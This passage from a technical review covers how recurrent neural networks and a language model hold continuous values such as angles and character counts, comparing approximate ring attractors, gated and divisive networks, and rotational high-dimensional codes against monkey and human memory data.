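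Without an error, $y$ stands still and $z$ quickly returns to its place. With a small error, $z$ still returns quickly, but $y$ moves slowly, at a speed proportional to $\varepsilon$. By Fenichel's theorem, a manifold of the same shape then survives close to the old one, at a distance that shrinks with $\varepsilon$. Activity near this slow manifold still moves towards it, and activity on the manifold can leave only through an edge, if there is one.

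The theorem requires the original fixed points to form one connected piece that is bounded and includes its edges, such as a ring, a torus or a line segment. Everywhere on this manifold, nearby activity must be pulled back at a rate clearly above zero in every direction except those along the manifold. The equations must be smooth, so units with a sharp threshold, like the two above, need an extra argument. Finally, the error must be small enough and vary gently enough from place to place.

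The theorem does not specify how small that is. In the networks trained on the fly's wiring, a slow ring may well have survived a 1 per cent change in all the weights, but the drift along it was too fast for the ring to be useful.

Ságodi and colleagues checked the prediction on several ring models. When they added random errors to the weights of Noorman and colleagues' six-neuron network, the ring broke up into between 2 and 12 fixed points, half of them stable and half saddles. The number depended on which weights changed and in which direction but, over a range of sizes, not on how large the change was. Infinitely large networks with random connections plus a rank-2 part should have a full ring. Simulated networks of finite size instead had a few fixed points or a limit cycle, arranged on a ring. In very small networks, even the ring disappeared, leaving only a slow plane.

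One method of building ring networks, which sets the eigenvalues only at a few chosen points on the ring, failed a condition of the theorem. In a ten-neuron network built this way, the activity returned after a nudge of 0.01 within the plane of the ring, but typically moved away permanently after nudges a thousand times smaller in other directions. Establishing an approximate attractor therefore requires checking that the ring attracts activity from every direction, as well as finding slow points arranged in a ring.

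### From drift speed to memory error

The memory error has a simple upper limit. A state that never moves faster than $v_{\max}$ cannot be further than $v_{\max}t$ from its starting point after a time $t$, so

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; v_{\max}\,t$$

This limit matters mainly for short delays, and the layout of the fixed points matters more for long ones. On a ring, the drift is a function of one angle, $d\theta/dt = f(\theta)$. If $f$ crosses zero, stable points and saddles alternate around the ring, and every memory ends at a stable point. If $f$ is never zero, the activity keeps travelling round the ring, and the error can reach 180 degrees.

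Take a ring with 12 stable angles, 30 degrees apart, and a saddle midway between each pair. Every memory drifts to the nearest stable angle, so the final error is at most 15 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, it is 7.5 degrees on average. To see how quickly the error builds up, let the drift be

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -v_{\max}\sin(12\,\theta)$$

with a top speed of half a degree per second. Solving this equation gives the errors in the table.

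| Delay | Upper limit from the drift speed | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.5° | 1.5° | 0.9° |
| 10 seconds | 5° | 4.8° | 3.0° |
| 30 seconds | 15° | 11.1° | 6.4° |
| Unlimited | none | 15° | 7.5° |

After three seconds, the network still holds 45 and 50 degrees as clearly different values, although it can store only 12 values in the long run. Its attractor has dimension 0, like the chain of stable states that Koulakov and colleagues proposed, but during any normal trial the activity fills a ring, which has dimension 1.

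The final error also depends on where the saddles lie between the stable points. If each saddle lay right next to a stable point, some memories would drift almost the full 30 degrees to the next stable point, and the average final error would be close to 15 degrees.

These figures leave out noise. If the ring also diffused like the spiking network of Compte and colleagues, random movement would add a typical error of about 13 degrees in three seconds, far more than the drift does, so making the ring flatter would hardly improve the memory.

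The argument also works in reverse. Ságodi and colleagues prove that if a network has an attracting slow manifold with a top speed of $v_{\max}$, then adding a term no larger than $v_{\max}$ to its equations can cancel the drift and turn the manifold into a continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far the network is from a continuous attractor. But there may be no set of weights that produces this term.

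### Slow rings in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues then trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units on two tasks, starting from random connections. In one task, the network had to track a direction for 256 steps while receiving a changing angular velocity. The other task was a version of the monkeys' eye-movement task, with a delay of 50 to 400 steps between the target and the signal to respond.

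The successful networks had a slow manifold with the topology of the remembered variable. Most had a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of points varied widely between networks. In the example networks whose eigenvalues were examined closely, one eigenvalue stayed near zero around the ring and the next was clearly separated from it. Learned weights can therefore produce a ring of slow states without the regular layout of a designed ring.

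A less common solution to the eye-movement task used a torus. The activity moved around small cycles, and the remembered angle determined which cycle it was on. The intrinsic dimension was therefore 2, although the network remembered only one angle. Position within the cycle carried no information about that angle, and the readout ignored it.

In the velocity task, the average error after 256 steps stayed below the limit set by the top drift speed. When the networks ran for much longer, the error depended mainly on the number of fixed points, in roughly inverse proportion. Two networks that were equally accurate at the trained duration could differ greatly in accuracy later. Networks that tracked two directions at once formed a slow torus with isolated fixed points, and the same limit held for the sum of their two errors.

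Ságodi and colleagues' training method made some of these results likely. They added noise to the units at every step, which forces a network to pull its activity back to the states it uses. They also read the angle out as a weighted sum, which makes it harder for a network to store the angle in the timing of an oscillation. They analysed only networks whose squared error was below 1 per cent of the squared output, a typical error of less than about 6 degrees for an angle. Networks trained without noise might store the angle in other ways.

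Ságodi and colleagues point out that slow changes in recorded delay activity are compatible with an approximate attractor. This makes the theory harder to refute, because over a few seconds an exact ring, a ring of 12 stable points and a very slow limit cycle all look alike. Over much longer delays without noise, the error would stay at zero on the exact ring, level off on the ring of stable points, and keep growing towards 180 degrees on the limit cycle. In an animal, diffusion may hide these differences, and perturbing the activity during the delay would be a more direct test.

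### Memory in gated networks

Engineers usually build memory into an RNN with gates, which are learned signals that control how much of its old state each unit keeps. The two common types are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019), Jordan, Sokół and Park show that the GRU is a step-by-step version of a continuous-time system. Without input, each unit follows

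$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\tanh(c_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the unit's state at step $t$, $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $c_t$ is the feedback from the other units, which also passes through a gate. Rearranging gives

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = (1-z_t)\left[-h_{t-1} + \tanh(c_t)\right]$$

This is the rate equation with a time constant of $1/(1-z_t)$ steps. With a gate at 0.999, the unit changes a thousand times more slowly than with a gate at 0. But the gate cannot create a fixed point, because $z_t$ never quite reaches 1 and so the state stops only where $h = \tanh(c)$. A GRU can therefore slow the drift along a ring as much as a task requires, but an exact ring of fixed points would still need finely tuned feedback.

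*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (Gu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an analysis by Jordan and colleagues showed that GRUs struggle to learn continuous attractors and tend to form separate stable points instead. The GRUs and LSTMs that Ságodi and colleagues trained fit this description, with fixed points on slow rings. A network with separate stable points can still forget slowly, as the ring with 12 stable angles illustrates.

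### Dividing instead of gating

Gu and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, tried a different mechanism. In many parts of the cortex, a neuron's response behaves as if the brain divided it by the combined activity of a group of neurons, which is called divisive normalization. Their network has one excitatory unit $R_i$ and one inhibitory unit $G_i$ for each position:

$$\tau_R\frac{dR_i}{dt} = -R_i + \frac{\sum_j J_{ij}f(R_j) + I_i(t)}{\eta_i + G_i}$$

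$$\tau_G\frac{dG_i}{dt} = -G_i + \sum_j W_{ij}f(R_j)$$

Here $I_i$ is the input, $f$ is the response function, and the constant $\eta_i$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the weights $J$ and $W$, the constants and the time constants, all of which must stay positive. Both kinds of unit also receive noise.

In a simplified case, the division can correct a uniform change in the strength of the weights. Suppose that the units are linear and all divide by the same amount, $\eta+G$. If the weights return a pattern of activity multiplied by 2, division reduces this factor to $2/(\eta+G)$. When the factor is above 1, the activity grows, which raises $G$ and lowers the factor. The activity settles where the factor is exactly 1, the value needed to hold a memory. If all the weights in $J$ become 1 per cent stronger, the activity rises slightly and the factor returns to 1.

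Division cannot correct differences between patterns. If the weights multiply one pattern by 2 and another by 2.02, no single divisor brings both factors to 1, and the activity drifts towards the second pattern, so the network still has to learn to treat all angles equally.

Gu and colleagues used the same two kinds of task as Ságodi and colleagues. In the eye-movement task, the network received the target angle for 15 steps and then waited 50 to 400 steps without a target. It had to keep its output at zero until a signal cued it to report the angle. In the velocity task, it tracked a direction through a total turn of 216 to 720 degrees.

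The divisive network learned the eye-movement task, but the GRUs and LSTMs did not learn it at all. With 128 units, the divisive network's squared error was about 0.1 per cent of the squared output, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 2 degrees. On the velocity task, its typical error was closer to 10 degrees.

After the eye-movement task, most of the fixed points on the divisive network's ring were "marginal", meaning that a small disturbance along the ring neither grew nor faded noticeably. The top drift speed, measured in the output, was between 0.0001 and 0.001 per step. On an output circle of radius 1, the maximum drift over 400 steps is therefore between 2 and 23 degrees.

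Gu and colleagues applied the label "marginal" when the largest eigenvalue for one step was within 0.001 of 1, which is less strict than the label sounds. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, a memory close to a stable point would move a third of the way to it in 400 steps.

They also searched for the ring starting from the end of each trial, when the network was already reporting the angle. The output had to be zero during the delay, so the network may have held the angle in a different set of states, where the drift could be faster or slower.

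On the velocity task, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly had alternating stable points and saddles. Gu and colleagues report that saddles often outnumbered stable points in the divisive network, and they interpret these saddles as slow channels through which an input can easily move the state. But stable points and saddles have to alternate on an attracting ring, so their numbers should be equal. An excess of saddles suggests either that some weakly stable points were labeled "marginal" or that parts of the ring do not attract activity from every direction.

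### Was the comparison fair?

To help the gated networks, Gu and colleagues tried three learning rates, trained five networks for each configuration, and set the gates to favour old information at the start of training. They acknowledge that the gated networks might learn the eye-movement task with "task-specific tricks".

The starting settings still favoured the divisive network. Its units initially kept about 90 per cent of their state at each step, whereas a gate with the starting bias of 1 that Gu and colleagues chose keeps about 73 per cent. Without feedback, 0.5 per cent of a signal would survive the shortest delay, 50 steps, in the divisive network, but less than a millionth would survive in the gated ones. Training has to carry information about errors back across the same delay. With a starting bias of 5, a gate would have kept 99.3 per cent per step, and about 70 per cent of a signal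 would have survived 50 steps.

Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to a structural preference for separate stable points. This explanation is doubtful because many of the networks trained by Ságodi and colleagues remembered angles well with separate stable points. The gated networks may have been able to hold an angle but unable to learn how under these training conditions.

A better test of division came when Gu and colleagues replaced it with subtraction, so that $G_i$ subtracts from the input to $R_i$ instead of dividing it. This network learned both tasks, with errors similar to or slightly lower than those of the divisive network. After the eye-movement task, its ring was as flat as the divisive network's. Division therefore gave no clear advantage over subtraction for holding a value through a delay without input. On the velocity task, however, the subtractive network's ring contained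 many more stable points.

The divisive network's recurrent weights also had a lower effective rank, which Gu and colleagues define as the number of singular values needed to reach 99 per cent of the sum of their squares. Each singular value measures the strength of one of the independent patterns that make up the weight matrix.

| Network with 256 units | Velocity task | Eye-movement task |
|---|---|---|
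| Divisive | 35–38 | 28–31 |
| Subtractive | 51–52 | 37–40 |
| GRU | 240–241 | Did not learn |
| LSTM | 244 | Did not learn |

Gu and colleagues suggest that division lowers the rank by weakening the training signal for units with strong inhibition. But most of the difference from the gated networks remains when subtraction replaces division. ORGaNICs, another type of network with divisive normalization, learned the tasks with a much higher effective rank, which grew in proportion to the number of units.

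A simpler explanation is that the divisive network's weights must be positive. Positive weights have a large average, which alone forms one strong pattern that can account for most of the total. The starting weights strengthen this effect. If the spread that Gu and colleagues report for the starting weights is a standard deviation, the weights of a 256-unit network initially differ from their average by only about 6 per cent. A single singular value then accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total, so the effective rank starts at 1 and rises with training. The GRUs and LSTMs started with positive and negative weights around zero, so their effective rank was high from the beginning.

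Gu and colleagues found stronger evidence that a low rank is enough by directly limiting the rank of $J$ and $W$ in divisive networks. With 128 units and a rank of at most 8, these networks still performed well on both tasks. However, the activity's embedding dimension can be higher than 8, because each unit divides by its own $G_i$, so the activity can leave the flat space that the weights in $J$ define.

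### Stable colours in people and monkeys

A flatter ring does not always hold a value more accurately. Gu and colleagues tested their networks for up to 2,048 steps, much longer than the training trials. On the velocity task, the divisive network's error kept growing as noise moved the state along its ring. In the subtractive and gated networks, the stable points caused a small rounding error but then prevented further drift.

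Panichello and colleagues found that the colours people and monkeys remember drift towards a few stable colours, which is a similar compromise. *Stochastic attractor models of visual working memory* (2024) also describes discrete attractors as a way to correct the errors that diffusion causes.

Suppose that noise alone would cause a typical error of 15 degrees after four seconds, as in the spiking ring. Now add a pull towards the nearest stable colour with a time constant of 10 seconds. A memory that starts 20 degrees from a stable colour on the colour wheel moves 6.6 degrees towards it on average, but the random spread falls to 12.4 degrees. The typical total error is 14.1 degrees, slightly less than without the pull. For a memory that starts 40 degrees away, the bias is 13.2 degrees and the total error rises to 18.1 degrees. The pull therefore helps if most colours lie close to a stable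 one, and helps more when there is more noise.

This fits the finding that the pull is stronger when more colours are held in memory, since extra colours also increase the noise. In further experiments with people, Panichello and colleagues found that the pull adapted to the statistics of the environment, so the stable colours cannot simply be accidental errors in fixed weights, like those that break up a ring in Ságodi and colleagues' simulations. If some colours are more common than others, placing the stable points near them reduces the average error.

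Memory for the orientation of lines is harder to explain with a single ring. People's reports tend to shift away from horizontal and vertical, yet they vary least near those orientations. On a single ring, noise spreads memories apart near a point that repels them, while a stable point holds them together, so reports should vary most around horizontal and vertical. The errors also keep changing during the delay, so perception alone does not explain them. Yang, Zhang and Lim (2024) account for the pattern with a network in which separate sensory and memory modules interact (*Sensory-memory interactions via modular structure explain errors in visual working memory*).

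## Why a network may use more dimensions than the variable needs, 2019 to 2026

An approximate attractor keeps a remembered value close to the one set by the stimulus, apart from slow drift. A network can instead pass the value from one pattern of activity to another during the delay, as long as the value reaches the readout in time for the response. The activity then covers many more directions in state space than are needed to represent one number. Since 2019, theorists have been studying the advantages and disadvantages of this for a network.

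### Fixed delays, random delays and timing

Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A Diverse Range of Factors Affect the Nature of Neural Representations*, trained RNNs on several short-term memory tasks to find out when networks hold a memory in persistent activity and when they pass it along a sequence of neurons. The delay has a large effect on which occurs. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, summarise this and similar work as showing that fixed delays tend to produce sequences or rotations, while random delays tend to produce persistent activity at fixed points.

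With a fixed delay, the output has to be right only at the end, so the readout can take the value from whichever neurons are active then. If the signal to respond can come at any time, one set of output weights has to work throughout the delay. This is easiest if the activity stays constant.

A sequence of activity also tracks elapsed time. Zhou, Seay and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks*, trained networks of 256 units to remember which of two cues they had received and compare it with a second stimulus. Most of these networks settled at fixed points. Networks that also had to predict the second stimulus, whose timing depended on the cue, developed sequences with more dimensions. They made the comparison accurately early in training, while their activity still had few dimensions. The number of dimensions rose later, as the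 networks learned the timing, which suggests that the extra dimensions mainly tracked time.

People seem to learn such timing even when they don't need it. In the same study, they did worse at the memory task when the experimenters reversed the usual pairing of cues and delays. In *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, Bi and Zhou (2019) identified four factors that strengthen time signals in tasks without a timing requirement, including anticipation of coming events. In their networks, time and the remembered content occupied orthogonal subspaces.

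### Loading a memory from the side

Even a network that ends the delay at a fixed point can use extra dimensions on the way there. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, looked for the input that leaves the strongest memory at the end of the delay. Two linear units show why this input may not point along the direction that holds the memory. With time in units of $\tau$, let

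$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = 3x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2$$

The first unit holds its value because its feedback cancels its leak. The second unit drives the first while its own activity fades. After a few time constants, the first unit has reached $x_1(0) + 3x_2(0)$.

An input of size 1 leaves a memory of 1 if it goes only to the first unit, and 3 if it goes only to the second. The best input of size 1 drives both units, in the ratio 1 to 3, and leaves a memory of 3.16. This input lies at 72 degrees to the axis that holds the memory. If the connection has strength 10 instead of 3, the angle is 84 degrees.

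This requires one-way influence. In a network with symmetric connections, the best input points along the memory. Stroud and colleagues optimised networks of 50 nonlinear units with and without this symmetry. Networks without it remembered well when their initial activity was orthogonal to the later memory, and worse when it lay in the memory's subspace. Symmetric networks showed the opposite pattern.

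If input enters a network along its most amplifying directions, a decoder trained on activity late in the delay fails on earlier activity, even though the activity ends at a fixed point. Stroud and colleagues found this failure in 438 prefrontal neurons from one monkey and 625 from another, recorded while the monkeys remembered one of six locations. Input in a random direction would also cause it. To distinguish the two explanations, they fitted a 20-dimensional linear model to the first second of activity after the cue appeared and identified the model's most amplifying and most persistent directions. At first, the differences between locations lay largely in the amplifying directions and overlapped with the persistent ones no more than expected by chance. The pattern then reversed. This result is more specific evidence for input along amplifying directions than poor cross-temporal decoding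 is, but it depends on how well a linear model describes averaged firing rates.

Stroud and colleagues also trained networks to remember a location, varying only when in the trial the output had to be correct.

| When the output had to be correct | Code during the delay |
|---|---|
| From the start of the cue | Stable throughout |
| Only after the signal to respond | Largely sequential, and entirely so with a fixed delay |
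| From shortly before the signal could come | Changing at first, then stable |

Only the last kind of training reproduced the monkeys' activity. The number of dimensions a trained network uses therefore depends partly on the kind of training, which many modellers choose for convenience.

Loading from the side makes the memory larger but does not necessarily improve its signal-to-noise ratio. In the two-unit example, noise that enters the second unit also grows threefold on its way to the first. If both units receive independent noise of equal strength, the variance of the memory grows 10 times as fast as in a single integrator. The square of the largest signal is also 10 times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. The extra dimension helps if the input is weak or if the readout adds noise.

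### The best linear memory in noise

In *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, Ritter and Chadwick (2026) argue that extra dimensions can also reduce the effect of noise inside the network. They optimised linear networks to distinguish two stimuli after a delay, in some cases with a penalty on activity. They measured performance by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the average responses to the two stimuli divided by the noise variance, both measured along the best readout direction.

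A single unit shows what limits an attractor here. Suppose that a brief stimulus shifts the unit by 1, that the unit decays at a rate $a$, and that noise of strength $\sigma^2$ has been running for a long time. After a delay $T$, the signal is $e^{-aT}$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2/2a$, so

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{2a\,e^{-2aT}}{\sigma^2}$$

The ratio is highest when the time constant $1/a$ is twice the delay, or 6 seconds for a 3-second delay. A slower unit keeps more of the signal but also more of the noise that came before the signal. A perfect integrator keeps all the noise it has received, so its ratio falls to zero.

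The ideal memory would respond only to input from the moment of the stimulus. A single decaying unit always gives the most weight to the latest input. In a chain of units, activity takes time to reach the end, so the last unit mostly reflects earlier input. Rotation narrows the period of input that the memory reflects, because combinations of oscillations can rise and fall more sharply than combinations of decays.

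During optimisation, a network of two units went through all these mechanisms. It first became an approximate line attractor. Then one pattern of activity began to drive the other, forming a chain. Finally, the second pattern fed back on the first with the opposite sign, which made the activity rotate. With long-running noise and no limit on connection strength, the best two-unit chain has 2.1 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the best single unit, and the best rotating pair has 2.8 times. The rotating pair's activity turns by about 109 degrees between the stimulus and the readout.

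Larger optimised networks combined the two mechanisms. The stimulus entered one pattern of activity and then passed through a series of planes, rotating in each. Adding neurons improved the signal-to-noise ratio of the chains and the optimised networks but not of the attractors. As neurons were added, the total squared activity rose exponentially in the chains, stayed the same in the attractors and fell in the optimised networks.

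For a remembered angle $\theta$, Ritter and Chadwick used four neurons. The network split the input into a cosine and a sine and rotated each in its own plane:

$$x(t,\theta) = \cos\theta\;v_1(t) + \sin\theta\;v_2(t)$$

At any one moment, the states for all angles form a flat ring, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2. This ring moves through four dimensions during the delay, so "high-dimensional" in the title describes the memory's path over time, not the number of values it holds.

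### Eight locations in the prefrontal cortex

Ritter and Chadwick looked for rotation in Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues' recordings of monkeys remembering one of eight locations. They described the average firing rate of neuron $i$ as

$$r_i(t,\theta) = w_{0,i}(t) + f(\theta)\,w_{1,i}(t) + g(\theta)\,w_{2,i}(t)$$

All neurons share the functions $f$ and $g$, which depend only on the location, while each neuron has its own time courses $w$. The model needs 37.5 per cent as many parameters as one that gives every neuron eight separate time courses, and it explained 73 per cent of the variance on average. In all 12 sessions that passed a reliability check, a model with two functions predicted held-out trials better than one with any other number of functions. The fitted functions resembled a cosine and a sine.

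At each moment, the model places the eight locations on a nearly flat ring. The narrow Gaussian tuning curves in the earlier ring example would need more than two functions. But this test leaves out components too weak to stand out from the noise, so the real ring could bend through more dimensions than the model's ring does.

The ring encoding location lay in one plane early in the delay and in a nearly orthogonal plane later. The population's activity followed a curved path much like that of the rotating network. The signal-to-noise ratio fell after the stimulus and then levelled off, as it did in the optimised model. Simulated attractors and chains did not reproduce this combination. An attractor network whose inputs are largely orthogonal to its later activity, as Stroud and colleagues proposed, reproduced the change of plane but followed a simpler path.

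Panichello and colleagues had reported that classifiers trained on the response to the cue still worked during the delay. Both results can be true because Ritter and Chadwick measured the largest angle between two planes. Two planes can be orthogonal by that measure even if they share a direction, which a classifier could use.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published three reviews alongside Ritter and Chadwick's unrevised preprint. All three reviewers objected that the comparison included only linear attractors. Nonlinear attractors can correct errors, and only a nonlinear network can have several separate stable points.

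This objection is strongest for discrete memories, because a continuous attractor cannot correct small shifts along its ring. But nonlinearity does weaken the assumption about earlier noise. The spiking ring of Compte and colleagues had no bump before the cue, so earlier noise could not disturb a stored position. The assumption matters in Ritter and Chadwick's own analysis, where a perfect integrator is the best single unit if the period of noise before the stimulus is only as long as the delay.

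Two reviewers also thought the chain was a weak comparison, because Ritter and Chadwick had set some of its parameters by hand. In the comparison of activity, each link had a strength of 5. Activity at the end of a ten-unit chain grows with the ninth power of this strength, so links of 0.5 would make that activity a billion times smaller, though noise entering late in the chain would then matter more. For larger networks, Ritter and Chadwick did compare rotation with an optimal chain, and rotation still had the higher signal-to-noise ratio. One reviewer saw no convincing advantage of rotation over chains in either performance or similarity to the recordings.

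Another objection was that each network had to remember for a fixed time, which favours a memory that arrives at the right moment. Ritter and Chadwick report that two-unit networks also developed rotation when optimised for all delays up to a maximum, even with a single readout. This only partly answers the objection, because they did not show the same for the larger networks.

The third reviewer mainly objected that the preprint never defines "rotational". If it means that the connection matrix has complex eigenvalues, rotation is one region in a continuous range of networks with one-way influence, called non-normal networks. The optimisation moved smoothly from a chain to a rotation. The reviewer asked for a measure of non-normality to compare these networks with those of Stroud and colleagues, and for a test across recording sessions to distinguish the two accounts. Without such a test,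 the recordings are better evidence that the code changes than that it rotates.

### Rotation without noise

One reviewer pointed out that Sharma and colleagues had found similar rotations without adding noise or penalising activity. Their networks received a stream of numbers and had to repeat each one after a fixed number of steps. With a delay of three steps, a network has to hold four numbers at once, the latest and the three before it. The researchers gave it only two units, so the numbers had to share directions in state space, an arrangement they call temporal superposition.

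Early in training, a linear network pointed inputs of every age towards the readout, which made old and new inputs hard to tell apart. It then spread them out by age into a spiral. Each input turned and shrank at every step, and pointed most strongly towards the readout when it was three steps old.

Let $w_s$ be the direction of an input that is $s$ steps old, and let $c$ be the readout. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the expected error in a long sequence is proportional to

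$$(c\cdot w_3-1)^2+\sum_{s\neq 3}(c\cdot w_s)^2$$

The sum penalises any response to inputs of the wrong age and has the same form as the variance that random input noise would add to the output. Other inputs therefore create much the same problem as noise. This result is consistent with Ritter and Chadwick's explanation, but it shows that noise and energy costs are not the only possible reasons for rotation. With this error measure, a single unit can remove at most 11 per cent of the squared error, while two units in a spiral can remove about 30 per cent.

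Holding inputs for longer also reduces the number of variables a network can represent. Sharma and colleagues gave a two-unit nonlinear network five input variables of unequal importance. It represented all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, and eventually only the most important one at longer delays.

### Activity against noise

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, asked which linear network best returns a single number after a delay $T$. If the weights must stay small, the best solution approaches a line attractor of rank 1 for all but very short delays. If the activity must stay low instead, the best networks have a high rank. They keep the memory signal very small for most of the delay and amplify it just before the readout.

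Ordinary training that starts from small weights also tends towards the rank-1 solution, so a trained network with few dimensions is weak evidence that few dimensions are best for a brain.

Saving activity has a cost. Let $E_x$ be the total squared activity that an input of 1 produces, and let $E_q$ be the output variance that noise of strength 1 produces. If the readout has a fixed length of 1 and returns the input exactly, then

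$$E_x E_q \ge T^2$$

For a single decaying unit, the minimum $E_x$ is 2.7$T$, at which $E_q$ is $T$. A chain of 100 units can lower $E_x$ to about 0.03$T$, but its $E_q$ must then be at least 32$T$. Extra dimensions help much less when a network must balance $E_x$ and $E_q$. If a single unit's time constant equals the delay, the product of $E_x$ and $E_q$ is 1.85$T^2$, so a larger network can reduce it by at most 46 per cent.

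The same inequality limits the signal-to-noise ratio in Ritter and Chadwick's networks. For a brief stimulus, the ratio cannot exceed the total squared activity up to the readout divided by $\sigma^2T^2$. A perfect line attractor whose noise starts with the stimulus reaches this limit. A linear network with a better ratio than this attractor must therefore be more active during the delay, and it can have less activity overall only if its activity dies away after the readout. The attractor in their comparison of activity had a time constant 1,000 times as long as the delay, so it stayed active long after the readout.

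Extra dimensions can also be hard to see in recordings. In Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity networks, the rank of the weights grew while the participation ratio of the activity stayed small. Amplification makes the last patterns much larger than the early ones, so the last patterns account for most of the variance. Yet a small push to an early, weak pattern can greatly change the output. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised sensitivity to noise, the participation ratio rose with the rank.

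Networks trained to reproduce a choice signal from the mouse anterior lateral motor cortex, which helps to plan movements, showed signs of this mismatch. Those with noise and a moderate penalty on activity best matched the recordings. In these networks, pushing the activity along directions in which it varied little could reverse the choice, as earlier work had reported for the mouse cortex. But the mice only had to remember left or right, so this is not evidence about a continuous value.

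### The case for few dimensions

A memory that depends on timing does not extend easily to new delays. With the best rotating pair of units and a fixed readout, the output falls to 47 per cent of the correct value if the signal to respond comes after one and a half times the expected delay. After twice the expected delay, the output is close to zero and has the wrong sign (−9 per cent). Without noise, a line attractor would still return the full value.

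Beiran and colleagues (2023) compared low-rank RNNs with unrestricted-rank ones on timing tasks in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*. They found that confining the dynamics to a few dimensions helped the networks extrapolate beyond their training conditions. A likely reason is that a network with fewer dimensions has less freedom to find a separate solution for each training example.

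Their tasks required networks to produce time intervals, so low-dimensional networks may not remember a frequency or an angle more accurately. But their result shows that performance at the trained delay is an incomplete test. Ritter and Chadwick optimised for accuracy at known delays, where rotation has the advantage. An animal that cannot predict when it will need a memory may do better with a code that does not change during the delay, even if noise makes it less accurate.

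### A character count in a language model

A network may also spread one value over several dimensions to keep similar values apart. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The model can continue text with a fixed line width and put the line breaks in the right places. To do so, it must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) rather than single characters.

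Gurnee and colleagues wrapped text at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's internal activity for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it took six principal components to explain 95 per cent of their variance. Ten learned features of the activity each responded to a range of counts. These ranges were wider at higher counts, much like the tuning curves of neurons.

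The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity in these six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

Extra dimensions can move neighbouring values further apart, so the same noise is less likely to confuse them. In a simplified example, 150 values evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 are 0.042 from their neighbours. If the curve also goes around twice in a second plane and three times in a third, and all three circles are shrunk equally to keep every point at a distance of 1 from the centre, the spacing rises to 0.090. Using a separate dimension for every value would separate them even more, but it would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the rippled curve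 as the best compromise between separating the values and limiting the number of dimensions. The same reasoning applies to a ring of neurons with narrow tuning.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a 2026 follow-up, applied the line-wrapping test to open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

An RNN has only its current state, so it must maintain the remembered value throughout the delay, and any shift along a ring carries forward. A language model instead stores a representation of each earlier token and combines information from these representations whenever it processes a new token, through a mechanism called attention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many attention heads, the units that perform this step, together build the count from the lengths of the tokens in the line. The count can still be imprecise, and decoders that Gurnee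 and colleagues trained on the model's early activity had a typical error of 5 characters. But the stored representations do not fade or diffuse as the model processes later tokens, so the curve needs neither a slow direction nor a pull that returns activity to it.
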